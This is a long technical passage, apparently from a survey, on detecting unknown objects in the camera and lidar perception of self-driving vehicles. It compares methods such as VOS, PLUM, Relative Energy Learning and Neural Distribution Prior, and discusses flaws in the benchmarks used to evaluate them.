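Here wₖ is a learned weight for class k, which helps because some classes are much more common than others. A small network φ then converts the energy E into the probability that the object is unknown, q = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(E))). The loss is −log q for a virtual outlier and −log(1 − q) for a real object, and VOS adds it to the usual detection losses. After training, q is the OOD score. On the driving dataset BDD100K, VOS had an mAP of 31.3%, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary detector.

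VOS assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud, as the Mahalanobis score does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, NPOS, that selects boundary samples by estimating density without assuming a fixed shape. Researchers have also adapted virtual outliers to lidar detectors.

### Sensitive layers and box size

*SAFE* (2022), short for "sensitivity-aware features", leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate network on features from the backbone layers that respond most strongly to OOD inputs. The outliers used in training are known objects in adversarially altered images, so the method needs no proxy objects.

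The table shows results for detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on general photographs from COCO and OpenImages, another large labelled collection. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compiled the figures and introduced PLUM, the last method listed.

| Method | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | FPR95, OpenImages |
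|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 75.9% | 80.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 77.5% | 60.0% | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| VOS | 86.5% | 45.9% | 88.7% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 92.0% | 23.9% | 95.3% | 14.0% |
| PLUM | 95.1% | 24.4% | 97.5% | 13.9% |

*FPR95 counts boxes on ID images as positive.*

SAFE's advantage depends on the training data. When the detector was trained on Pascal VOC, a photo dataset with 20 everyday classes, SAFE's AUROC on COCO was 78.6%, versus 83.6% for the energy score.

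PLUM addresses a problem with using one threshold for all boxes. A distant car fills a small box and a car at the edge of the image is cut off, so both can look unusual although they belong to a known class. PLUM measures a Mahalanobis distance to the known classes, then compares each box only with training boxes of similar size and the same contact with the image border. If n is the number of those training boxes, the rank of a new box is

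u = (1 + number of training boxes that look at least as unfamiliar) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 training boxes look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, u is 0.005. A detector that flags boxes with u below 0.05 should flag at most 5% of known objects in every size group, if the training boxes are representative of those on the road.

The false alarm rate varies much more between groups when all boxes share a single ranking than it does with PLUM. At a nominal rate of 5% on BDD100K, the actual rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% with a single ranking and from 2.6% to 5.8% with PLUM. This matters for a vehicle because distant cars would cause many of the alarms under a single ranking.

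Lee and colleagues also tested PLUM's distance at different layers. On Pascal VOC, its average AUROC was 93.0% at the end of the backbone but only 65.0% at the last layer before the logits. The later layers are specialized for the known classes and can discard features that distinguish unknown objects. VOS creates its outliers at the last layer before the logits, which may limit what it can learn.

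### Detectors with an "unknown" class

VOS, SAFE and PLUM examine boxes that a detector has already drawn. Open-set object detection instead adds an "unknown" class to the detector and tries to locate unknown objects. According to Montoya and colleagues, such methods add their own loss terms and usually train on labelled or pseudo-labelled unknown objects. Software assigns pseudo-labels, for example to a region that looks like an object but matches no human label. The detector can then learn to draw a box there instead of treating it as background.

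A related aim is open-world object detection. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) traces the term to a 2021 paper and describes the task as perceiving every object in a scene, whether or not its class appeared in training. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an object. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan define an object as the smallest visible entity that holds at least minimal interest for an observer, which doesn't settle whether a detector should draw a box around a manhole cover.

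### Errors in the standard benchmark

Most OOD methods for object detectors are evaluated with the test that Du and colleagues introduced with VOS. A detector trained on Pascal VOC or BDD100K processes images from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain none of its classes. Every box it predicts on those images counts as an unknown object, and every box it predicts on the ID test images counts as a known one.

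Montoya and colleagues inspected the OOD images by hand and found known classes in many of them. For Pascal VOC, 106 images showed people or parts of people, 142 showed dining tables, and four contained other known classes. The tables are easy to overlook because the labels often list only the food and cutlery on them. If the detector correctly reports a table, the benchmark counts the box as an unknown object.

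Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, used a detector with more than 500 classes to search the OpenImages part of the benchmark. They found known objects in 104 of 1,852 images, and because some images contained several, these objects made up about 13% of all detected objects. Including those 104 images raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

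Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images, which the benchmark treats as ID, contain at least one unknown object. If a detector draws a box around one of these objects and the OOD score flags the box, the benchmark counts that as a false alarm. Developers then have to raise τ to keep 95% of the boxes, which lets more unknown objects through.

These labelling errors make OOD methods look worse than they are, but missing boxes can make the whole system look better. Montoya and colleagues counted the images on which Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that starts from candidate regions, drew no box at all:

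| Detector | Trained on | No box, COCO | No box, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 35.8% | 27.4% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | Pascal VOC | 32.6% | 24.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 45.3% | 59.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | BDD100K | 40.4% | 53.7% |

In the worst case, AUROC and FPR95 were calculated from only 41% of the images, so the other 59% had no effect on either metric, however many unknown objects they contained.

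Lee and colleagues cited these criticisms in November 2026 but still reported PLUM's results on the standard benchmark. PLUM's AUROC of 97.5% therefore does not measure performance on ignored objects either.

### An example with ten unknown objects

Suppose a test drive includes ten unknown objects and 100 correctly detected known ones. Detector A draws boxes around three of the unknown objects. Two of them have higher OOD scores than all 100 known objects, and the third has a higher score than 70 of them. Counting the unknown–known pairs in which the unknown object scores higher gives:

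AUROC = (100 + 100 + 70) / (3 × 100) = 90%

With the threshold set to accept 95 of the known objects, A flags two unknown objects, mislabels one and misses seven. The AUROC calculation excludes the seven it misses.

Detector B draws boxes around eight of the ten. Five of those eight score higher than every known object, and the other three each score higher than 60 known objects. Its AUROC is (500 + 180) / 800, or 85%.

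| Detector | AUROC | Flagged | Misnamed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 85% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

*Invented results.*

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but detector B draws boxes around five more objects. A's AUROC could even rise to 100% if it failed to draw a box around the object it misclassified.

### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark, also called FindMeIfYouCan, to count ignored objects. They removed images with known classes, added new images and checked them by hand. The benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, "near" images show objects similar to a known class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes and bears (dogs), benches (chairs) and laptops (televisions). "Far" images show other unknown objects. Detectors trained on BDD100K have a single group, called "farther" because its images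 differ even more from the training images, as measured with CLIP.

A box counts as locating an object if the area they share is at least half of their combined area. Two measures then describe what happened to the labelled unknown objects:

- Unknown recall = flagged objects / all unknown objects
- Normalised open-set error = misnamed objects / all unknown objects

The remaining objects are ignored. The table gives results on the COCO images for Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. YOLOv8 is a fast convolutional detector, and RT-DETR is a transformer that uses object queries.

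| Detector | Group | OOD score | AUROC | Flagged | Misnamed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Near | GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | GEN | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN | Farther | LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95% |
| YOLOv8 | Near | LaRD | 78.6% | 18.8% | 24.9% | 56% |
| YOLOv8 | Far | LaRD | 82.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 76% |
| YOLOv8 | Farther | LaRD | 98.2% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 95% |
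| RT-DETR | Near | Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76% |
| RT-DETR | Far | Mahalanobis | 87.2% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 93% |
| RT-DETR | Farther | Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% |

*GEN is a variant of entropy; LaRD scores features from inside the network. The ignored share is the remainder. The AUROC for YOLOv8 on farther objects appears under "Mahalanobis" in the original results, the method on which LaRD builds.*

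Montoya and colleagues conclude that objects close to the known classes are easier to locate but more often mistaken for a known class, while distant ones are more often ignored. All three detectors flag a larger share of near objects than of far ones, and also misname a larger share. For Faster R-CNN, the share flagged falls by more than half from near to far objects, but AUROC differs by only three points and so would not have revealed the drop.

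Detectors misname near objects more often partly because they draw boxes around them more often. Among the objects it located, Faster R-CNN misnamed about 35% of near ones and 44% of far ones, while YOLOv8 misnamed 57% and 47%. Among located objects, similarity to a known class therefore has no consistent effect on misnaming in these results.

Box counts from Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They built near and far sets of 1,000 images each, and YOLOv10 trained on Pascal VOC predicted 946 boxes on the near images and 440 on the far ones. The far set includes some scenes with no recognisable object, which explains part of the difference.

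The farther group is harder to interpret because both the detector's training data and the test images change. RT-DETR is also an exception to the pattern, flagging 25.0% of farther objects. Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO, so it had probably learned to draw boxes around many of the supposedly unknown objects. Its COCO results are therefore a poor test of unfamiliar categories, but they suggest that pretraining on many kinds of object may help a detector locate things outside its final class list.

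VOS training slightly raised the share of farther COCO objects that Faster R-CNN flagged, from 4.2% to 6.0%, using LaRD in both cases. For the ordinary Faster R-CNN, only 21% of the flagged boxes in this group matched a labelled unknown object. Some of the others may have marked real objects that nobody had labelled, so the true figure could be higher.

Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold t* to find more unknown objects, since t* is usually chosen for known classes only. A lower t* would give the OOD score more boxes to check, but it would also put more boxes on background and raise more alarms to sort out.

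### Training a detector to draw fewer boxes

Wu and colleagues instead fine-tune a detector on about 2,000 images of objects that resemble its known classes but do not belong to them, and label these objects as background. The table shows how many boxes remain on OOD images for detectors trained on BDD100K.

| Detector | Images | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
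| YOLOv10 | Near | 701 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10 | Far | 666 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 2,576 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | 1,634 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR | Near | 3,145 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR | Far | 1,220 | 426 | 240 |

*Boxes that still carry a known-class label, on 1,000 images per group.*

YOLOv10 lost only about one percentage point of mAP on the known classes. The method can also correct a specific mistake with little data. Fine-tuning on 100 images of horses reduced the number of horses labelled as pedestrians from over 1,000 to about 300.

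This is a good result if false boxes are the main danger, for example in a system that brakes for pedestrians that aren't there. It may make things worse when a horse is standing in the road. Wu and colleagues count every missing box on an OOD image as a success, so their result improves when the detector goes from misnaming the horse to ignoring it. They do not measure unknown recall, which would show how often this happens.

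Developers could use the same images to teach the detector an "unknown" class instead of background. Training would then encourage the detector to keep the box and change only its label. Developers would need to test separately whether this works as well, because the detector would have to learn what unknown objects have in common.

### From general photographs to roads

The share of objects ignored in FindMeIfYouCan is not an estimate of the share a vehicle would miss, because the test photographs differ from driving scenes. BDD100K trains a detector on streets, whereas the test photographs may show a plate of food or a bear in a forest. An object on a road is often smaller and farther away, which makes it harder to find, but the familiar road around it may make the detector more likely to draw a box there.

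High AUROC values also do not transfer easily to other data. When known objects come from street scenes and unknown ones from general photographs, a score can separate them by the type of photograph rather than by the objects. Lee and colleagues checked for this by placing boxes on empty background, where AUROC should be 50%. For the detector trained on Pascal VOC, PLUM reached 73.5% with OpenImages, so part of its success there did not come from the objects. With BDD100K, the values stayed within six points of 50%, which is reassuring for PLUM but does not rule out the problem in other methods. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

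Background can mislead the detector itself. In examples from Wu and colleagues, the detector labelled a monkey on grass as a bird and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. Road scenes have different backgrounds, so the detector will probably make different mistakes there.

Standard detectors missed most of the unusual objects in CODA's real driving scenes, which supports the broader concern about ignored objects. CODA's stricter overlap requirements prevent a direct comparison with FindMeIfYouCan. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses synthetic outliers in training to address street scenes specifically.

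For the example vehicle, the team should record whether the detector flags, mislabels or misses each staged obstacle, at several distances and several values of t*. It should group the obstacles by the known class they most resemble, because the detector is likely to fail differently on a toy car than on a wooden pallet. The segmentation network's pixel alarms should stay active where the detector draws no box, because otherwise the camera would give no warning of a pallet that the detector misses.

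## Flagging unknown points in lidar scans

An object detector can miss a pallet completely, but a lidar segmentation network can give an OOD score to every laser point on it. However, there may be very few such points.

### Few points, hidden surfaces and rare classes

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded their STU dataset with a lidar whose 128 beams cover a vertical angle of 45°, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35° apart. The gap between them is about 6 cm at 10 metres and 25 cm at 40 metres. The smallest obstacle in the example specification is 15 cm high, so two or three beams hit it at 10 metres, but at most one does at 40 metres, where it may lie entirely between two beams. No score can flag an object that returned no points, so a moving vehicle may need several scans before a beam hits the obstacle.

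A lidar scan usually shows only the side of an object that faces the sensor, and the object hides the road behind it. Training with pasted outliers is therefore harder for lidar scans than for camera images. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out that an object copied from elsewhere has the wrong point density and unrealistic edges.

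Known classes also differ greatly in how many points they contain. SemanticKITTI, a widely used set of street scans from a 64-beam lidar, has a label for every point within 50 metres. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the dataset's points, while people, bicycles and traffic signs each often account for less than 1%. A network trains on so few bicycle points that its confidence may be as low for a real bicycle as for an unknown object.

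### The STU dataset

STU has 70 sequences with unknown objects. Two show objects the team came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway, and the other 68 are staged. Two spotters watched the ends of a quiet road while a third person put out objects and a driver went past them at up to 50 km/h. The objects include chairs, ladders, yoga mats, balloons and stuffed animals. Nekrasov and colleagues checked the miscellaneous classes of SemanticKITTI and nuScenes to make sure none of their objects appeared there.

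Nineteen sequences are for validation and 51 form a test set with hidden labels. Some objects are up to 150 metres away, but scoring stops at 50 metres because the SemanticKITTI training labels do. Scoring also excludes objects with fewer than five points. An obstacle 15 cm high and wide would rarely return five points at 40 metres, so STU barely tests the hardest case in the example specification.

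The first methods tested on STU came from image research. All of them used Mask4Former-3D, a lidar network that predicts masks much as Mask2Former does.

| Score | AP | FPR95 | Recall quality | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.17% | 58.05% | 16.75% | 8.81% |
| Void classifier | 3.92% | 78.60% | 17.64% | 6.91% |
| Maximum logit | 0.95% | 81.49% | 26.14% | 1.77% |
| RbA | 0.81% | 100.00% | 24.04% | 2.69% |
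| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11% | 82.37% | 2.25% | 1.86% |

*STU test set. FPR95 counts unknown points as positive.*

Recall quality is the share of unknown objects that a method finds. A predicted object counts as a match if it and the real object share more than half of their combined points. Panoptic quality multiplies an F1 score for objects, which also penalises false objects, by the average overlap of the matches.

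These AP values are well above chance. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 193,879,969 scored points in the validation set, of which 87,499 belong to unknown objects, so random scores would have an AP of about 0.05%. The values are still far too low for use in a vehicle, and they fall quickly with distance. The ensemble's AP was 8.5% for points 10 to 20 metres away, 0.4% at 30 to 40 metres and 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres.

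### Why methods from image research failed

Nekrasov and colleagues found that the lidar network often gave wrong labels with high confidence. It labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with a high logit, and it often mistook large objects for pedestrians or vehicles. As in camera images, the maximum logit and RbA miss unknown objects that the network scores highly as a known class. The ensemble did better because the predictions of its three networks sometimes differed for such objects.

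At least some of the objects could be recognised in camera images. The team applied camera methods to the front camera and scored only the lidar points within its view. RbA's AP on the validation set was 37.1% with the camera, compared with 1.6% with lidar. The comparison is not exact, because the camera covers only part of the scene and its labels do not line up perfectly with the points. But a gap this large suggests that the lidar network's features were a major part of the problem. Camera networks can be pretrained on huge image collections, whereas Mask4Former-3D learned from a few driving datasets.

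RbA was also at a disadvantage because Nekrasov and colleagues left the network's decoder unchanged instead of adapting it as in the original camera version.

### REAL, APF and LiON on SemanticKITTI

Before STU, researchers mostly tested lidar methods by treating leftover categories of an existing dataset as unknown. In SemanticKITTI, these are "other structure" and "other object", which include rubbish bins and advertising posts. Three methods from this period tried different ways of preparing a network for unknown points:

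- REAL (2022) gives the network extra logits and trains them on known objects that it has enlarged or shrunk.
- APF (2023) learns prototypes of the known classes and generates artificial features that resemble none of them.
- LiON (2025) inserts shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and trains the network to abstain on them.

Li and colleagues compiled the results:

| Method | Network | AUROC | AP |
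|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Cylinder3D | 84.90% | 20.08% |
| APF | Cylinder3D | 85.60% | 36.10% |
| LiON | Cylinder3D | 92.69% | 44.68% |
| Maximum logit | Mask4Former | 90.73% | 53.86% |
| RbA | Mask4Former | 78.86% | 55.23% |
| UEM | Mask4Former | 93.15% | 61.73% |

The maximum logit on a newer network has a higher AP than all three specialised methods on an older one, so the table cannot show which method is best. Success on SemanticKITTI also does not predict success on STU, where the maximum logit's AP drops from 54% to 1%. Li and colleagues note that SemanticKITTI's leftover categories contain little variety. Those categories also make up a different share of the points than unknown points do in STU, which affects AP directly.

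### Relative Energy Learning

Relative Energy Learning, from 2025, makes its own outliers out of road points. Its procedure, Point Raise, has four steps:

1. Pick a random road point and collect its neighbours within 25 to 75 cm.
2. Pull the more distant neighbours towards the sensor, which turns a flat patch into a compact cluster.
3. Lift each point by its own random height of 25 to 75 cm.
4. Label the cluster as an outlier.

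The patch already has the density of a real scan at that distance, so the method needs no external objects. A small added branch then computes two logits per known class, a positive one for the class itself and a negative one that training raises on outliers. The OOD score is the relative energy:

ΔE = log [Σ exp(negative logits) / Σ exp(positive logits)]

Suppose there are only two known classes, road and car. A point on asphalt and a point on an armchair both have positive logits of 4 and 1, so the ordinary energy score cannot separate them. If the negative logits are 0 and 0 for the asphalt but 5 and 1 for the armchair, the relative energies are −3.4 and 1.0. The negative logits therefore make it possible to flag the armchair point even though its positive logits look like road.

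On the STU test set, the method reached an AP of 10.17% and reduced FPR95 to 21.69%. When Li and colleagues replaced the raised patches with unlabelled points from the training scans, AP on the validation set fell from 10.68% to 1.52%.

### Neural Distribution Prior

The same team published Neural Distribution Prior in April 2026. It keeps the negative logits but changes the outliers, the score and the use of void regions.

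The new procedure, Perlin Raise, creates smoother outliers than Point Raise, which gives every point an unrelated height. It uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics artists use for natural-looking textures. Perlin Raise computes this noise over a patch of road with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres and selects the 30% of points with the highest values. It lifts each selected point by 0.4·g metres, where g runs from 0 at the lowest selected value to 1 at the highest, then keeps only the largest connected cluster. Neighbouring points rise by similar amounts, so the result looks like a rounded lump.

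**Extended energy.** The basic score is now

S = log [Σ exp(all logits) / Σ exp(positive logits)]

This equals −log p, where p is the total softmax probability of the known classes when the negative logits are included. In the example above, S is 0.03 for the asphalt and 1.29 for the armchair.

**Learned reweighting.** A fixed score treats all classes alike, although the network is usually less sure about rare ones. The method multiplies S by a weight w that depends on the whole pattern of logits:

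1. Compress the point's logits into a vector e of 16 numbers.
2. Compare e with a learned table that stores typical patterns for the classes, and combine the best-matching entries into a second vector, z.
3. Compute w = 1 + max(0, a), where a is a learned weighted sum of e and z.

The weight is never below 1, so it can raise the scores of suspicious patterns but cannot lower the score of an ordinary bicycle. If w were 3 for the armchair and 1 for a bicycle with the same S, the armchair's score would be three times as high. Learned weights worked much better than a fixed formula that corrects for class frequency. With the ordinary energy score, validation AP was 56.88% without correction, 23.87% with the fixed formula and 66.54% with learned weights.

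**Soft labels.** Void regions in lidar scans contain many bins, parking meters and lamps. A network that treats them as certain outliers tends to learn those few objects. Neural Distribution Prior gives void points a target of 0.9 instead of 1 and stops pushing once the network's output reaches it. The training loss is

max(0, 0.9 − q)

where q is the score converted into a probability of being unknown.

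The team tested these parts on the STU validation set:

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Void regions only | 2.09% | 22.51% |
| Void regions and synthetic outliers, same hard labels | 11.03% | 8.28% |
| Synthetic outliers only | 67.10% | 1.92% |
| Fixed score instead of learned weights | 58.69% | 3.02% |
| Full method | 74.24% | 1.43% |

The synthetic outliers account for most of the result. Adding void regions with hard labels almost cancels their benefit, while adding the same regions with soft labels produces a gain of 7 points. This is a strong reason not to train a lidar detector on whatever the annotators left unlabelled.

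### High AP but few complete objects

On the hidden test set, Neural Distribution Prior has an AP of 61.31%, about 12 times that of the deep ensemble. Its object-level results are much weaker. Its recall quality is 25.58%, so about three in four unknown objects have no adequate match, and its panoptic quality is 24.99%.

The published scores also give the share of reported objects that are correct, which is FR / (2R − F), where R is recall quality and F is the F1 score for objects.

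| Method | AP | Objects found | Reported objects that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.95% | 26% | 1% |
| Relative Energy Learning | 10.17% | 34% | 7% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.31% | 26% | 40% |

*STU test set. The last column is calculated from the published scores.*

Neural Distribution Prior finds no more whole objects than the maximum logit does, but a much larger share of its detections are correct. Its high AP mostly reflects large, nearby objects. Some of the objects counted as missed were probably flagged at a few points, but their outlines were too inaccurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method draws inexact boundaries because it has no real unknown objects to learn from.

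FPR95 needs the same care. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, 30 of them on an unknown object. At the method's test FPR95 of 3.30%, the detector finds 28 or 29 of the 30 but also flags 3.30% of the other 99,970, or about 3,300 points. Fewer than 1% of the flagged points belong to the unknown object. At ten scans a second, the planning software would receive about 33,000 false points per second. A vehicle would need a stricter threshold, and neither AP nor FPR95 shows how many unknown objects the detector would still find at that threshold.

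Average panoptic quality on the known classes barely changes on an ordinary STU sequence, at 52.4% compared with 52.7% for the unmodified network. But the result for road falls from 71% to 40%, while terrain rises from 31% to 65%. The drop for road matters for the example vehicle because its object alarm depends on knowing where the road is. This drop may be specific to that sequence, because road stays at 93% on SemanticKITTI.

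### Newer results on STU

AP on the validation set has continued to rise during 2026:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Recall quality | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Energy Learning | 10.68% | 9.60% | 49.34% | 10.62% |
| LIDO | 27.53% | 34.86% | 31.92% | 21.23% |
| ReinSeg | 35.67% | 10.61% | – | – |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 74.24% | 1.43% | 50.50% | 38.63% |
| COVAL | 89.00% | 0.13% | 67.92% | 57.95% |
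| RGDB | 90.03% | 0.08% | 65.71% | 60.52% |

LIDO, by Mosco and colleagues, trains without outliers of any kind. It pulls the features of each known class towards a prototype and trains a second set of features to be long vectors for known points. Points with short vectors, or far from every prototype, get a high anomaly score. LIDO's AP on the hidden test set is 14.99%, the highest among the methods here that train without outliers and have a test result.

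ReinSeg adds images from eight cameras to LIDO. It improved AP by 5.65 points over an adapted LIDO without images, but Zhang and colleagues found that a similar module trained without images gave about half of that gain.

The newest method, RGDB, comes from *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) and combines two detectors. One classifies points and learns from synthetic outliers. The other reconstructs each point's features from six learned prototypes of ordinary scenes, then uses a Mahalanobis distance to test whether the error is unusual. The two make different mistakes. When both were set to flag 0.1% of ordinary points, the classifier missed 678 objects entirely, and the reconstruction detector flagged at least one point on 249 of them.

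RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, whereas Neural Distribution Prior and COVAL use one. For the reconstruction detector alone, adding earlier scans raised AP from 76.10% to 83.59%. This helps with small objects, since beams that miss an obstacle in one scan may hit it in the next.

Each validation scan has about 98,900 ordinary points, so RGDB's FPR95 of 0.08% means about 79 false points per scan, alongside 42 correct ones. This is a large improvement on 3,300 false points. After grouping points into objects, RGDB found 1,531 objects, missed about 800 and reported 331 false ones in 1,960 scans. At ten scans a second, that would be a false object roughly every 0.6 seconds, although many could be repeats of the same mistake.

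Validation scores probably overstate how well these methods work. Neural Distribution Prior's recall quality was 50.50% on the validation set but only 25.58% on the hidden test set. RGDB's figures come only from the validation set, so they do not show that it would beat Neural Distribution Prior by the same margin on the test set. Results can also depend on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues trained RGDB's classifier on its own, its AP fell from 87.26% to 63.89% as training continued.

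### Do raised road patches resemble the test objects too closely?

Like most STU objects, raised patches are compact, less than about a metre high, and stand on the road. A network trained on such patches may therefore have learned to flag any unexpected bump rather than unfamiliar objects in general. This would still be useful for the example vehicle, because anything 15 cm high in its path should trigger an alarm. It would not help with flattened cardboard or a load hanging from a truck, and it could cause false alarms at speed bumps and piles of leaves.

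Results may depend strongly on how well the shape of the synthetic patches matches the test objects. Of the two methods from Li and colleagues, Relative Energy Learning, which uses jagged patches, had a validation AP of 10.68%, while Neural Distribution Prior, which uses smooth ones, reached 58.69% even without learned weights. The methods also differ in other ways, including how heavily outliers count in training, so patch shape may not explain the whole difference.

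On the other hand, the networks flag many chairs and ladders, though they never saw either labelled as an outlier. Perlin Raise moves points straight up, off the paths of their laser beams, and leaves the road behind the lump visible. Real objects have neither flaw, so the networks can't be relying only on signs of editing.

SemanticKITTI offers a partial test with different objects. Relative Energy Learning reached an AP of 67.32% there, compared with 61.73% for UEM and 53.86% for the maximum logit on the same type of network. Bins and advertising posts look little like a lump in the road, so training on raised patches seems to help the network detect other kinds of object too. Neural Distribution Prior did slightly better, at 70.12%, but this is weaker evidence of generalization because void regions can contain the same kinds of object as the test.

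Jiang and colleagues made the outliers more varied by adding boxes, cylinders, ellipsoids and random solids. They moved existing points along their laser beams onto the new surfaces, which keeps the sensor's pattern intact. They trained both of RGDB's detectors on a mixture of these solids and Perlin patches, so the benefit of the extra shapes is unclear.

A different dataset would be a better test. Mosco and colleagues consider STU's scenes simple. When they inserted synthetic objects into three other lidar datasets, LIDO's AP was between 4% and 11%. On the real objects of DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues measured an AP of 4.44% for LIDO and 12.57% for RbA, the highest of any method, though RbA's FPR95 was 100%. They trained every method without outliers, so they did not test whether raised patches help as much on DriveOSS as on STU.

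The team building the example vehicle can test this by training one detector on raised patches and another on solid shapes, with the same network and number of outlier points. The staged objects should include flat and overhanging ones as well as boxes and chairs. The team should also test both detectors on speed bumps, drain covers and broken asphalt with nothing on the road, where a detector that had only learned to find bumps would flag the road surface itself.

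## Flagging unknown objects in lidar object detectors

Flagged lidar points mark where something strange is, but a vehicle's planning software also needs whole objects to track. A lidar object detector supplies them as three-dimensional boxes, each with a centre, length, width, height, heading and class. An OOD score can mark a box as unknown but, as with camera detectors, cannot flag an object that has no box.

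### From points to boxes

A scan is an irregular list of points, so a detector first turns it into a regular grid. Two widely used designs, PointPillars and CenterPoint, work in four steps:

1. Divide the space around the vehicle into cells. PointPillars uses vertical columns, called pillars. CenterPoint has one version with pillars and another with small blocks, called voxels.
2. Summarise the points in each cell as a feature vector.
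3. Combine neighbouring cells in a convolutional network. This produces a feature map, a grid of feature vectors that covers the scene as seen from above.
4. Predict boxes from the map. PointPillars places preset anchor boxes at every position and computes a class and a corrected size for each. CenterPoint looks for peaks in a map of likely object centres and predicts a box at each peak.

An OOD score can use a box's class logits, its size, and the feature vector at its position in the feature map. Size is especially useful with lidar, which measures it directly. For example, a four-metre-long box labelled "pedestrian" is suspicious no matter how high the detector's confidence is.

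### A first comparison with pasted objects

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) believed that their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, was the first to study this problem. A detector learns its known classes and a "background" of everything else, so in one sense no object lies outside its training. They therefore defined out-of-distribution (OOD) objects relative to the training examples of the known classes. They tested only objects that the detector had put a box around, such as a bike rack that it labelled "pedestrian" with 86% confidence.

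For each box, the team took the feature vector at the position of the anchor box that had produced it. Using the whole feature map would have mixed in other objects and the surroundings.

The test used street scans from the KITTI dataset and a PointPillars detector for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The team took unknown objects from a simulator and real scans, matched their intensity to KITTI's and pasted their points into KITTI scans. Each object kept its original distance but got a random direction. The team used an object only if the detector gave it a confidence above 0.3.

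| Score | All objects | Simulated | Marked "ignored" in KITTI | Mistaken for pedestrians | Unusual vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Normalising flow | 90.3% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.8% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Predictive entropy | 83.5% | 85.3% | 78.7% | 86.9% | 80.6% |
| Mutual information | 60.5% | 45.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 67.5% |

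*AUROC, averaged over three runs. The objects mistaken for pedestrians include potted plants, bike racks and signs; the vehicles include scooters and excavators.*

The flow and the softmax score perform almost equally overall, but the flow is 9 points better on objects mistaken for pedestrians and 10 points worse on the "ignored" ones. Mahalanobis distance is best on unusual vehicles. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of test objects. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several methods, but this can increase false alarms. If two scores each have a 5% false-alarm rate on known objects, flagging a box when either score is high can produce a rate of up to 10%.

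### Missing shadows and other signs of pasting

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that pasting objects into scans makes an unrealistic test. A real bike rack 1.2 metres high, standing 10 metres from a sensor mounted 1.8 metres above the road, hides the 20 metres of road behind it, but a pasted rack leaves those road points in the scan. The pasted points may also differ in intensity from the rest of the scan, and a method could use either difference instead of recognising the object.

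Huang and colleagues left out the shadows because their detector had already seen pasted objects in training, where pasting is a common way to add variety. That makes pasted objects less likely to cause detection errors, but signs of pasting could still affect an OOD score.

On unmodified scans from nuScenes, the normalising flow had an AUROC of 67%, the lowest of the seven methods that Kösel and colleagues compared. The detector and the lidar also differed, so pasting may not explain the whole drop from 90%.

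### Training on distorted known objects

To avoid testing on objects pasted into scans, Kösel and colleagues treated rare labelled classes in nuScenes as unknown. The validation scans contain 4,513 objects from these classes, including 3,332 that people push or pull, such as carts, 620 pieces of debris and 37 animals. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that a detector can flag carts than that it can flag debris.

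The team removed every training scene that contained one of these objects, about 35% of the data, because the detector might otherwise have learned to treat them as background. A real vehicle's training data probably does contain unlabelled carts, so its detector may ignore more of them than this test suggests.

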